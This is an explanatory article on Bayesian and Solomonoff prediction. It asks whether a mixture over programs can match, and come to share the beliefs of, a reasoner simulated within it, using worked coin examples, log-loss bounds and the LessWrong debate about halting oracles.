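# Can a Bayesian reasoner adopt the predictions of a computable model that runs its own inference procedure?

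## What is being asked?

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty in which a reasoner divides its confidence among several hypotheses about where its data come from, and shifts that confidence among them as the data arrive. It is named after the Reverend Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes Bayes's problem as inferring the chance of an event from how often it has happened and how often it has failed to happen.

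In most applications of Bayesian reasoning, the hypotheses concern simple quantities, such as the bias of a coin or the rate of a disease. But a hypothesis can also be a computer program that simulates a person, runs a learning algorithm, or carries out the same Bayesian calculation as the reasoner. If such a program predicts the data well, can the reasoner come to make the same predictions? And if the program also draws conclusions about the world, does the reasoner end up believing them?

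### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A drawer holds five coins. Three are fair, and two are bent so that they land heads 75% of the time. Someone takes out a coin at random and tosses it. Before any toss, the hypothesis "the coin is fair" has probability 0.6, and the hypothesis "the coin is bent" has probability 0.4. These are the prior probabilities. This example simplifies one from *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), which uses three kinds of coin.

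The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually came up. If the first toss lands heads, the likelihood is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.75 for the bent one. Bayes' theorem combines the two quantities:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The result is the posterior probability. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the fair coin and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 for the bent coin. The denominator is their sum, 0.6. After one toss of heads, each hypothesis therefore has a posterior probability of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

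The reasoner also needs a probability for the next toss, called the predictive probability. It is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. After one head it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.

| Tosses so far | Probability of fair | Probability of bent | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
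| heads, heads | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The 65% in the last column is the reasoner's predictive probability of heads. Neither hypothesis assigns heads that probability, since no coin in the drawer lands heads 65% of the time. Orloff and Bloom teach their students that priors and posteriors are for hypotheses, and predictive probabilities are for data. Much of the disagreement about reasoners inside hypotheses comes from confusing the probability of a hypothesis with the probability of data.

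The weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions is the mixture. For any sequence of observations x, it is

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) × h(x)

where h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to the sequence and w(h) is the prior weight of h. In the coin example the mixture gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.375. Dividing by 0.6, the probability of the first head, gives 0.625 again. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out both routes to the forecast. On one, the Bayesian holds a single fixed probability distribution over whole sequences and conditions on what has happened. On the other, the Bayesian runs a pool of predictors and adjusts their weights according to their record. The forecasts are identical, and it is the image of the pool that makes it natural to ask what happens when one of the predictors is a thinker.

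### Hypotheses as programs

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, for Bayesian purposes, "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" all express essentially the same concept, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation after every history of observations. A fair coin is the rule that always gives heads a probability of one half. A deck of cards in a known order is a rule that gives probability 1 to a single card each time. The Bayesian calculation uses only these probabilities, not the mechanism people tend to imagine behind them. Because it needs all of them, "the coin lands heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" is only a partial hypothesis. It covers many different rules, so it doesn't determine a likelihood.

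A program can serve as such a rule. In Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an undated introduction in the form of a dialogue, a hypothesis is a program that takes in the bits seen so far and outputs the probability that the next bit is a 1. One example is Laplace's rule of succession, which outputs (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M ones and N zeros. Before any bits are seen, this probability is 1/2. After three zeros, the rule gives a fourth zero a probability of 4/5.

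Laplace's rule is a small example of a reasoner inside a hypothesis. Its forecasts are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally probable and updates on each toss. When another Bayesian reasoner includes the rule as a program in its mixture, the rule is one hypothesis with one prior weight. The outer reasoner scores the rule's forecasts and does not need to know that any learning goes on inside it.

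Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is Bayesian prediction with a mixture over every program, in which shorter programs weigh more. A program that is n bits long receives a weight of 2 to the power −n. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012) describes this as each extra bit making a program half as likely. The weights must not add up to more than 1, but if "0", "1" and "01" were all valid programs, their weights alone would come to 1.25, as Arbital points out. The usual remedy is a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another.

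Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the preference for short programs with two examples in Python. One prints zeros for ever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, which requires a counter and a second loop. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has more weight and so shifts the forecast towards another zero. However, which program is shorter depends on the programming language, and Neth stresses that a sufficiently contrived language would reverse the order. Solomonoff predictors based on different languages may therefore disagree sharply early on.

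A mixture this large is attractive because, over any sequence of data, it is guaranteed to predict almost as well as each program in it, including some that reason very well.

### Computable, and nearly computable

Including every program makes the calculation impossible for any computer to carry out exactly. Calculations can be uncomputable to different degrees, and the degree affects whether a reasoner's own procedure can be among its hypotheses.

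A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy, such as ten decimal places, in finite time. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same definition, with an error of at most 2^−n for every n. A hypothesis is computable if a single program can calculate every probability in it this way.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards it, even if we can't tell how close they are. The probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to a particular string of bits is lower semicomputable. We can estimate it by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints the string. The total can only rise, and in the limit it reaches the right value. But we can never tell how much is still to come, because a program that has printed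 nothing for a million steps may print the string on the next step or run forever without printing anything. There is no general method for telling which it will do, a fact known as the halting problem.

The probability of the next bit is harder to approximate than the probability of a string. It is a ratio, the probability of the longer string divided by the probability of the shorter one. The estimates of both probabilities increase over time, but an increase in the denominator lowers the ratio, so the estimate of the forecast may move in either direction. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that these next-bit probabilities are not even lower semicomputable. They are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but there is no way to tell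 when it has settled, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

If some of the weight sits on programs that print the data so far and then nothing further, the mixture's probabilities for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. Neth describes two ways of treating the missing probability: rescaling the two probabilities so that they sum to 1, or reading the missing part as the probability that the sequence stops.

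### Whose inference procedure?

In the phrase "a model that runs its own inference procedure", "its own" can refer to the model or to the Bayesian considering it.

If "its" refers to the model, the phrase "runs its own inference procedure" covers any hypothesis that contains a reasoner of some sort. Laplace's rule is a simple example. Arbital describes a more elaborate one, a program that simulates the mathematician Terence Tao in a simulated room, and supposes for the sake of argument that specifying it might take a petabyte. If a computer can simulate a human being, Solomonoff's mixture includes programs like this, with extremely small but nonzero prior weights. The simulated reasoner need not resemble the Bayesian who evaluates the program. Tao, for example, presumably does not think by averaging over all programs.

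If "its own" refers to the Bayesian, the phrase describes a much more specific kind of model, an own-procedure hypothesis, which predicts by running the same procedure the Bayesian uses to make predictions. A simulated person is not an example, though it is easy to mistake for one. When a speaker in the Arbital dialogue says that Solomonoff induction "literally incorporates a copy of you thinking", "you" refers to a human being, not a Solomonoff predictor. Whether a Solomonoff predictor can have itself as a hypothesis is a separate question. That seems doubtful, because the hypotheses are programs and no program can compute the predictor's forecasts.

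Researchers are nonetheless studying hypotheses that use the reasoner's own predictions. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no known rule. A forecaster who has spotted the repetition has only a partial hypothesis. Kusum completes it by predicting a repeat for each even-numbered bit and using the Bayesian predictor's own probability for each odd-numbered bit. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

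Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) reach the same kind of hypothesis in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by studying agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings, which may contain other agents running similar algorithms. The standard convergence theorems for Bayesian prediction assume a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. For an agent that is part of what it predicts, that process includes the agent's own reasoning. The true hypothesis therefore includes the reasoner, and the theorems no longer guarantee convergence if the prior leaves that hypothesis out.

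### One forecast, three probabilities

A Bayesian can take more than one attitude to any kind of reasoning program. One such program might print a forecast for the next day every evening, such as "rain, 80%".

The reasoner considers two hypotheses about the weather, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Under the first, the chance of rain is whatever the program prints, and under the second, it is 0.2 every day regardless of the program. On Monday evening the program prints "rain, 80%", and Tuesday is dry. A dry day had probability 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so their posteriors are now 0.2 and 0.8. On Tuesday afternoon the reasoner reads the program's code, works through the day's measurements by hand, and expects it to print the same forecast that evening.

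There are now three probabilities to keep apart:

- The probability that the program will print "rain, 80%" tonight is perhaps 0.99, with a little held back for a slip in the arithmetic or a power cut.
- The posterior weight of the hypothesis that rain follows the program's figures is 0.2.
- The probability of rain on Wednesday, given that the program does print "rain, 80%", is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

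The 0.99 comes from predicting an output, which means assigning a probability to what an algorithm will print. This probability can be very high even if the program is useless for forecasting the weather, as with a broken machine that prints "rain, 80%" every night. The 0.2 reflects the program's record against the actual weather, and it changes as new weather is observed. If Wednesday is wet, the two hypotheses become equally probable again. The 0.32 is the reasoner's own probability of rain. Deferring to an output means taking the probability an algorithm prints for a claim as one's own probability for that claim. If the reasoner had done that, its probability of rain would have been 0.8.

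With enough successful forecasts, the weight of the program's hypothesis approaches 1, and the reasoner's probability of rain approaches the figure the program prints. The program might also print "a cold front is arriving" or the statement of a mathematical theorem. The reasoner's data are a list of wet and dry days, and the weight applies to the program's rain probabilities. Whether the reasoner also has reason to agree with the program's other conclusions is a separate question.

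Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued about this question in 2010. The argument began with Wei Dai's (2010) post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, about why humans can make philosophical progress at all. Dai used a Bayesian with a prior over computer programs as an example of a mind that could never realise its prior was wrong. Commenters were soon debating what such a Bayesian would make of a simulated human who did realise that the prior was wrong. Their test case was a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can identify which programs will eventually stop.

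## Does a Bayesian predict as well as any reasoner it can simulate?

A Bayesian predicts as well as any program in its mixture, in the sense that its forecasts can fall behind the program's by at most a fixed total amount, which depends only on the program's prior weight. This holds whether the program simulates a mathematician or a fair coin, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Dominance and the log-loss bound

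The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum with one term, w(h) × h(x), for each hypothesis. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(h) × h(x)

This property is called dominance. In the drawer of coins example, the mixture assigned two heads in a row a probability of 0.375, which is greater than the bent coin's term alone, 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.225.

To turn dominance into a statement about forecasts, we score each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is one bit if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, zero if it gave 1, and infinite if it gave 0.

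The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive forecasts for its parts, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A forecaster's total loss on x is therefore −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole. Taking −log₂ of both sides of the dominance inequality, which reverses its direction, gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1 / w(h))

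For a program with a prior weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million, the last term is 20. The program can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, however many observations there are. The mixture would lose 20 bits if it assigned probability 1/2 to each of twenty outcomes that the program predicted correctly with certainty. Over a million observations, the loss averages at most 0.00002 bits per observation.

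*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the extra loss as a constant regret against the best model in hindsight. The inequality holds for all programs at once, so nobody has to know in advance which one will predict best. Sterkenburg emphasises that it also holds on every finite sequence, so it doesn't depend on the data being typical.

Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, warns that this simple argument may take some time to absorb. It is confusing, he writes, that the constant depends on the prior weight alone, and that the posterior weights play no role in the bound. They do determine the exact gap at any moment, however. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior weight of h is w(h) × h(x) / ξ(x), and rearranging this gives

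lead of h over the mixture = log₂(posterior weight of h / prior weight of h)

A program has predicted better than the mixture only if its weight has grown from its prior value, w(h). Since the weight can't exceed 1, the program's lead in total log score can't exceed log₂(1 / w(h)) bits.

The constant can be enormous. A petabyte is eight quadrillion bits, so a petabyte-long program that simulates Terence Tao could beat the mixture by up to eight quadrillion bits. But the mixture also includes a fair coin, which loses one bit per binary observation, so the mixture's total loss is never much more than one bit per observation. The bound for the simulated Tao therefore doesn't improve on the coin's bound until there are more than about eight quadrillion observations.

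### A hypothesis that learns

Suppose a reasoner assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about a coin. Hypothesis A is that the coin is fair. Hypothesis B runs Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The coin then lands heads every time.

Hypothesis A gives a run of n heads a probability of 1/2^n. Hypothesis B gives it a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

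| Heads so far | Probability of the run under A | Probability of the run under B | Posterior of B | B's forecast of heads | Mixture's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.571 | 0.75 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.754 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/9 | 0.966 | 0.9 | 0.886 |

After eight heads, B's posterior is (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/256) = 256/265, or about 0.966. The forecast for heads is 0.966 × 0.9 + 0.034 × 0.5, or about 0.886.

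Within B, Laplace's rule raises the forecast of heads as heads accumulate, while the reasoner shifts weight from A to B because B has predicted better. After the first toss, the weights stay the same because both hypotheses gave heads a probability of 1/2, but the mixture's forecast still rises from 0.5 to 0.583 because B's forecast has risen. If the ninth toss is tails, B's forecast of heads drops from 0.9 to 0.818, its weight drops from 0.966 to 0.850, and the mixture's forecast drops to 0.771.

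Neither A nor B is the hypothesis that the coin favours heads. The reasoner still comes to expect heads, because B's calculation gives heads a high probability and B has most of the weight. Over the eight heads, A loses 8 bits, B loses 3.17 and the mixture loses 4.12. The mixture loses 0.95 bits more than B, just under the one-bit maximum set by B's prior weight of 1/2.

### Mixtures inside mixtures

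Since Laplace's rule amounts to a mixture over every possible bias, the reasoner in the example has a mixture inside its mixture. It would make exactly the same forecasts if it removed the inner one and assigned the weights directly. Suppose B is a mixture of simpler hypotheses b₁, b₂ and so on, with inner weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Then

w(A) × A(x) + w(B) × [v₁ × b₁(x) + v₂ × b₂(x) + …] = w(A) × A(x) + w(B)v₁ × b₁(x) + w(B)v₂ × b₂(x) + …

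The right-hand side is one flat mixture, in which each inner hypothesis has the product of two weights.

For example, a reasoner might give probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a program that runs the drawer calculation, starting at 0.6 for fair and 0.4 for bent. Replacing the program with its two hypotheses gives total weights of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for fair and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for bent. Both versions give the first toss a 0.55 probability of heads, and after one head both give 0.568 for the next. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists the fact that regrouping hypotheses leaves predictions unchanged among the desirable properties of Solomonoff's model.

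The bounds, measured in bits, add because the weights multiply. If a program has a prior weight of 2^−20 and gives one of its hypotheses an inner weight of 2^−10, that hypothesis can beat the outer mixture by at most 30 bits.

Researchers also build nested mixtures deliberately. Ryabko describes a mixture of Bayesian predictors, each designed for sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, with a different k for each predictor. The mixture learns to predict such sequences for every k. It also learns to predict all stationary processes (those whose statistics don't change over time), including those in which the next symbol depends on the entire past.

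Regrouping hypotheses does change their weights. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) discusses a mixture with a third of its weight on each of three hypotheses, one of which is an equal blend of the other two. Dropping the blend and giving each of the other two a weight of one half leaves every forecast unchanged. Lang regards these as different priors, while a commenter asks in what relevant sense they differ if the predictions are the same. For prediction, they don't differ. A reasoner could even put all its weight on B and never shift any of it, and its forecasts would still improve with experience, because all the learning would happen inside B. The posterior weight of a learning program is therefore a risky measure of how much the reasoner has learned.

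### Models that need not be true

The derivation doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, pointed this out in the discussion under his 2008 post on complexity and intelligence. He wrote that Solomonoff induction in its mixture form "makes no mention of the truth of its models". It requires only that the mixture include every computable probability distribution, and it then predicts as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, up to a constant.

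The point came up again the following year in a mailing-list exchange, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009). Wei Dai objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky answered that it is meant to match any computable distribution someone could put over the universe. If a physicist believes that the laws of nature are uncomputable but the physicist's own reasoning is computable, a program in the mixture makes the same forecasts. Dai agreed that such a person couldn't beat the mixture in a prediction game.

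Two weeks later, Dai described a game that the mixture does lose. Each player guesses the next bit, and the score is the number of correct guesses. An adversary with an uncomputable machine finds the bit to which the mixture assigns the higher probability and always makes the next bit the other one, so the mixture is wrong every time. A program that always guesses 0 is right every time the mixture guesses 1, which happens infinitely often, so its lead grows without limit.

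Yudkowsky replied that the proofs concern log loss, and that by this measure the mixture still can't lose by more than the usual constant. He expected its forecasts to approach 50%, and the bound confirms this. The mixture includes a fair coin, which loses exactly one bit per observation. On the adversary's sequence, the mixture loses more than one bit each time, because it always gives the actual outcome a probability below 1/2. If the fair coin's prior weight is 2^−20, these excess losses can't total more than 20 bits. The gaps between the mixture's forecasts and 1/2 therefore add up to less than 7 over the whole infinite sequence, so they must shrink to zero.

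However, dominance ensures only that the mixture does almost as well as its best member, and on some data even the best member is useless. Ryabko shows that for every predictor there is a binary sequence on which it loses at least one bit per observation, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### When do the forecasts converge?

Nearly matching a program's total loss is different from coming to agree with its predictions. Sterkenburg considers a stronger guarantee, that the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct bits of a sequence whenever some predictor's do, but rejects it as too strong.

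A Bayesian mixture containing Laplace's rule provides a small counterexample. Laplace's rule has half the prior weight, and the other half is divided among hypotheses that each predict tails with certainty on one toss and heads with certainty on all others. The hypothesis that predicts tails on toss 4 has weight 1/4, the one for toss 16 has weight 1/8, the one for toss 64 has weight 1/16, and so on. If the coin always lands heads, Laplace's rule approaches certainty of heads. But the mixture gives tails a probability of about 0.44 on toss 4, 0.45 on toss 16, and values ever closer to 1/2 on the later tosses where a hypothesis predicts tails, so its forecasts never converge.

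The mixture nevertheless has a lower total loss than Laplace's rule in the long run. Between the exceptional tosses it gives heads a higher probability than Laplace's rule does, and this saves more loss than its lower probability for heads adds on the exceptional tosses. A bound on the total loss allows a predictor to do worse on some tosses if it makes up the difference on others.

The trade is no longer possible, on average, if the data come from a hypothesis in the class. No forecaster can expect a lower log loss on coin tosses than one that uses the coin's true bias, and the same holds for any source. The mixture's expected extra loss is therefore zero or more at every step. Since the total can't exceed log₂(1 / w(h)), the expected extra loss per step must shrink towards zero. This is the idea behind the Solomonoff bound in Lang's account, which shows that the total expected prediction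 error is finite when a lower semicomputable probability measure generates the data. Sterkenburg states the corresponding theorem for any countable class: if the data come from one of its hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts converge to that hypothesis's forecasts with probability 1. Hutter (2003) also derives the rate of convergence in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*.

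In the strongest form of convergence that Ryabko considers, two forecasters come to agree about every future event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. A mixture converges this way to any source that it gives positive prior weight. Laplace's rule converges only in a weaker sense. If a coin's true bias is 0.7, the rule's forecast for the next toss approaches 0.7. But the true source gives probability 1 to the claim that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7, while Laplace's rule always gives it probability 0, because it spreads its weight over a continuum of biases and puts none on any single one.

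### The price of mimicking a powerful learner

A Bayesian could also try to copy a program's guesses without matching its probabilities. *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot 2024) examines what a Bayesian that a computer can run gives up by doing this. Belot studies programs he calls extrapolators, which read a string of bits and guess the next one. An extrapolator learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. On some inputs, it may run forever without giving an answer.

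Belot proves that every extrapolator has a computable Bayesian double, which makes the same guess as the extrapolator on every input. The double's guess is whichever bit it gives a probability above 1/2. We compute its probability that the next bit is 0 by starting at 1/2 and running the extrapolator one step at a time. If the extrapolator outputs 0 after k steps, we raise the probability by 10^−(k+1), and if it outputs 1, we lower the probability by the same amount. If the extrapolator never outputs a bit, the probability stays at exactly 1/2.

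The small margins keep the double computable. To find its forecast to ten decimal places, we run the extrapolator for only about ten steps, because a later answer could hardly affect those digits. But if the extrapolator takes fifty steps to answer, the double's forecast differs from 1/2 by only 10^−51. Such a Bayesian can guess every bit correctly and still have a log loss of almost one bit per observation, about the same as if it had forecast 1/2 every time.

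Belot acknowledges that this construction is peculiar, but he shows that no other could avoid the problem entirely. His main example uses a numbered list of all programs. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with k zeros and then a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. One extrapolator learns all of these sequences. It guesses 0 until the first 1 appears, counts the zeros before it, and then runs the program with that number. Its only mistake is on the first 1. If the data aren't self-describing, however, the program it runs may never produce an answer.

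An extrapolator that always answers can't learn every self-describing sequence. Belot proves that the same limit applies to computable Bayesians if learning means that the probability they assign to the correct bit approaches 1. A computable Bayesian can still guess correctly in the long run on all of these sequences, but only if it stays unsure on some of them. For any margin around 1/2, however narrow, there is a self-describing sequence on which its forecasts fall within that margin infinitely often.

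Such a Bayesian also can't assign probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, even if it knows that some program generates its data. There are only countably many computable sequences, so a prior that did this would divide all its probability among individual sequences. Belot shows that no computable prior of that kind can learn every self-describing sequence, even if learning requires only correct guesses.

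Solomonoff's mixture, which no computer can calculate, avoids the first problem but not the second. For every self-describing sequence, it includes a program that predicts each bit with certainty, so the mixture's total loss on the sequence is finite and the probability it gives the correct bit approaches 1. But it also gives weight to the fair coin, which assigns probability 0 to the set of computable sequences, so the mixture doesn't assign that set probability 1 either.

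### Programs outside the mixture

The log-loss bound requires the program to have positive weight in the mixture. If the weight is zero, log₂(1 / w(h)) is infinite, so the inequality doesn't limit how much the mixture's log loss can exceed the program's.

A mixture may still predict well for some sources outside its class. Ryabko gives the example of a mixture over all coins whose bias is a fraction, which learns to predict a coin of any bias because every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. But he also proves that this kind of approximation fails for some classes of predictors. For these classes, there is a predictor whose extra loss per observation, compared with the best member of the class, shrinks to zero on any data. Yet for every Bayesian mixture over the class, there is some data on which the total extra loss grows in proportion to the number of observations. This doesn't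 contradict the log-loss bound, because these classes are too large for a prior to give every member positive weight.

The results are far better when the data come from a member of the class. Ryabko proves that for any class and any rival predictor, some mixture over the class has an expected total loss that exceeds the rival's by at most 8 log n, plus smaller terms, after n observations from any member. He concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the real source, even if this makes good predictions impossible, than to combine a smaller set of models that are all wrong.

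The class for Solomonoff's mixture includes every reasoner that a program can simulate, as long as the program outputs the reasoner's forecasts as numbers. Dai suggested a reasoner who doesn't meet this condition, a person who believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100). BB(100) is a busy beaver number, part of a sequence that grows faster than any computable function. The person could prove that one bet is better than another without working out that probability. Log loss can't score a forecast that isn't output as a number, so the bound doesn't apply. Dai also imagined a person who uses uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts, and whose forecasts might beat the mixture's by more than any constant.

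## Does matching a reasoner's predictions mean sharing its beliefs?

The log-loss bound guarantees only that Solomonoff's mixture predicts almost as well as a simulated mathematician, but mathematicians also hold beliefs that they never turn into forecasts. Commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* argued about one such belief, that some device is a halting oracle.

### A box that no program can imitate

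We can picture a halting oracle as a box that takes in any program and correctly outputs whether the program stops or runs forever.

No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. We could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D itself. D loops forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong about D in either case.

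Letting the hypotheses in the mixture give probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help. Suppose the box works through a numbered list of all programs, and some hypothesis gives the infinite series of correct answers a probability of one in a million. The probability it gives the first N correct answers can then never fall below one in a million, so the probability it gives each next correct answer must approach 1. From some point on, the answer it rates more likely is always the correct one. We could then write a program that lists the answers before that point and outputs the more likely answer from then on, and this program would do what H can't. Every program in the mixture must therefore give the series probability 0, and so must the mixture.

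### The argument of 2010

One commenter set out the case that a Solomonoff reasoner could still become convinced. In slightly expanded form, it runs:

1. A human brain carries out a computable algorithm.
2. A human who sees enough evidence can become convinced that a box is a halting oracle.
3. The mixture includes a program that predicts as this human does, and if the box is genuine, that program may overtake the programs that rule out anything uncomputable.
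4. So the Solomonoff reasoner can become convinced too.

The commenter was unsure about the third step, and another commenter rejected the fourth. The second commenter wrote that, after the same evidence, the human thinks the box is a halting oracle, while the Solomonoff reasoner thinks it has seen something highly improbable that doesn't involve one. The human's program gave the observations a higher probability, but the human might just have been lucky.

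A defender of the argument replied that the reasoner computes the posterior of every algorithm, including the human's, and that if the human's algorithm has the highest posterior, the reasoner draws the human's conclusion. A critic answered that the defender had lost "a level of indirection", because computing what an algorithm outputs doesn't mean believing it, so the reasoner would correctly predict what the human says and still consider the human mistaken. A further reply was that no such level exists, because the reasoner's forecast is the weighted average of what the programs output.

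The last two comments are both right, but about different programs. One program might simulate a room containing the box and the human, and predict what the human will say. It gains weight when those predictions are correct, so the mixture could become almost certain that the human will say "this is a halting oracle" without changing its forecasts for the box. The argument needs a different program, one that might simulate the human, work out how probable the human considers each answer from the box, and output those probabilities as its own forecasts. This program gains weight when the box answers as the human expected, which moves the mixture's forecasts for the box towards the human's.

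Even then, the human's algorithm is unlikely to have the highest posterior. Suppose the human predicts well by following a simple rule, such as relying on the box's answers. A program of a few thousand bits could apply that rule directly. It would make the same forecasts as a simulation of the human, so the ratio between their weights would never change. If the simulation takes a petabyte to specify, the short program will always outweigh it by a factor of about 2 to the power of eight quadrillion. The mixture would predict as the human does while giving almost no weight to any program that simulates a person thinking about halting oracles.

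### What would they bet on?

A calculation can test the objection that the reasoner "has seen something highly improbable". Suppose the box has answered correctly for the first million programs on the list. Under a fair coin, that record has probability 2^−1,000,000, but under the mixture it is far more probable. If k of the million programs stop, a short program can run them all side by side until k have stopped, then output that the others never will. Apart from some fixed instructions, it needs only k and the number one million, which together take about 60 bits, including markers for where each number ends.

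The mixture's total loss on the million answers is therefore at most about 60 bits plus the length of the instructions. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the mixture guesses nearly all of the answers correctly. The short program would take extremely long to run, but Solomonoff's mixture places no limit on running time.

This program is an impostor because it matches the oracle for a million answers but has no information about later ones. The commenter who raised the objection gave another example, a box that answers "stops" only if some formal system contains a proof, shorter than 3^^^3 bits, that the program stops. In Knuth's notation for very large numbers, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion levels. No one could distinguish this impostor from a real oracle by running programs and waiting to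 see whether they stop.

A reply described a program that distinguishes the impostor from a halting oracle. The program searches all the proofs of that length for one showing that the program itself stops. If it finds one, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If the formal system proves only true statements, there can be no such proof, so the program stops. A halting oracle would answer "stops" and the impostor would answer "runs forever". Someone who believes the box is an oracle and someone who believes it is the impostor would therefore bet differently on its next answer, and they could settle the bet without running the program. But each such test works against one known formal system, and the first commenter asked how anyone could be sure they hadn't missed a system.

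A person might still give probability 0.9 to the claim that the box is right about every program. The mixture gives that claim probability 0, but it can give very high probability to claims that are settled by a deadline, such as that the next thousand answers will be correct.

The person's own forecasts can't express the 0.9 either. If the person's brain is computable and the forecasts form a single probability distribution, the proof about infinite series applies to them too, so they also give the complete series probability 0. The 0.9 is the person's confidence in a sentence, so a program that only reproduces the person's forecasts can't bring it into the mixture.

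### Beliefs without a deadline

Dai had already tried to show in 2008 that a human's expectations can differ from the mixture's. The example was a sequence that contains long runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, with busy beaver numbers as the lengths of the runs. Dai argued that after enough 1s, the mixture gives another 0 too low a probability, while a mathematician who suspected what the sequence was would still expect one.

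A simpler case shows how large this kind of disagreement can be. A mathematician who has seen n 1s in a row assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to the next bit being 0. The mathematician's probability that the run lasts another N bits is then (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the mathematician is certain that a 0 will eventually appear. A sceptic starts with probability 1/2 on "1s forever" and 1/2 on the mathematician's forecasts, and updates by Bayes' rule.

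| 1s so far | Mathematician: next bit is 0 | Sceptic: next bit is 0 | Mathematician: a 0 will ever appear | Sceptic: a 0 will ever appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.001 |

After 998 1s, the mathematician's and the sceptic's forecasts for the next bit differ by less than 0.001, yet the mathematician is certain that a 0 will eventually appear and the sceptic is almost certain that none will. The log-loss bound still holds. The mathematician has lost about 10 bits and the sceptic about 1. If a 0 then appears, the sceptic loses so much more on it that the mathematician ends up exactly one bit ahead, however long the run was.

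The disagreement affects bets with a deadline. After 998 1s, the mathematician gives a probability of 1/2 to a 0 within the next 999 bits, and the sceptic gives it 1/2000. But no observation can refute the claim that a 0 will appear someday. If the 1s continue, the mathematician loses about one bit each time the run doubles in length, but can remain certain that a 0 will appear.

In 2009, Dai turned a busy beaver sequence into a game that the Solomonoff reasoner loses. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever the next bit is. Someone who knows the rule behind the sequence can prove that always betting on 1 is best after the first few rounds, because the runs of 1s are so long that the tiny payments add up to more than a win on 0. The Solomonoff reasoner bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^−100. This happens when a run reaches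 a length that is easy to describe, such as twice the length of the previous run, and the reasoner is wrong each time.

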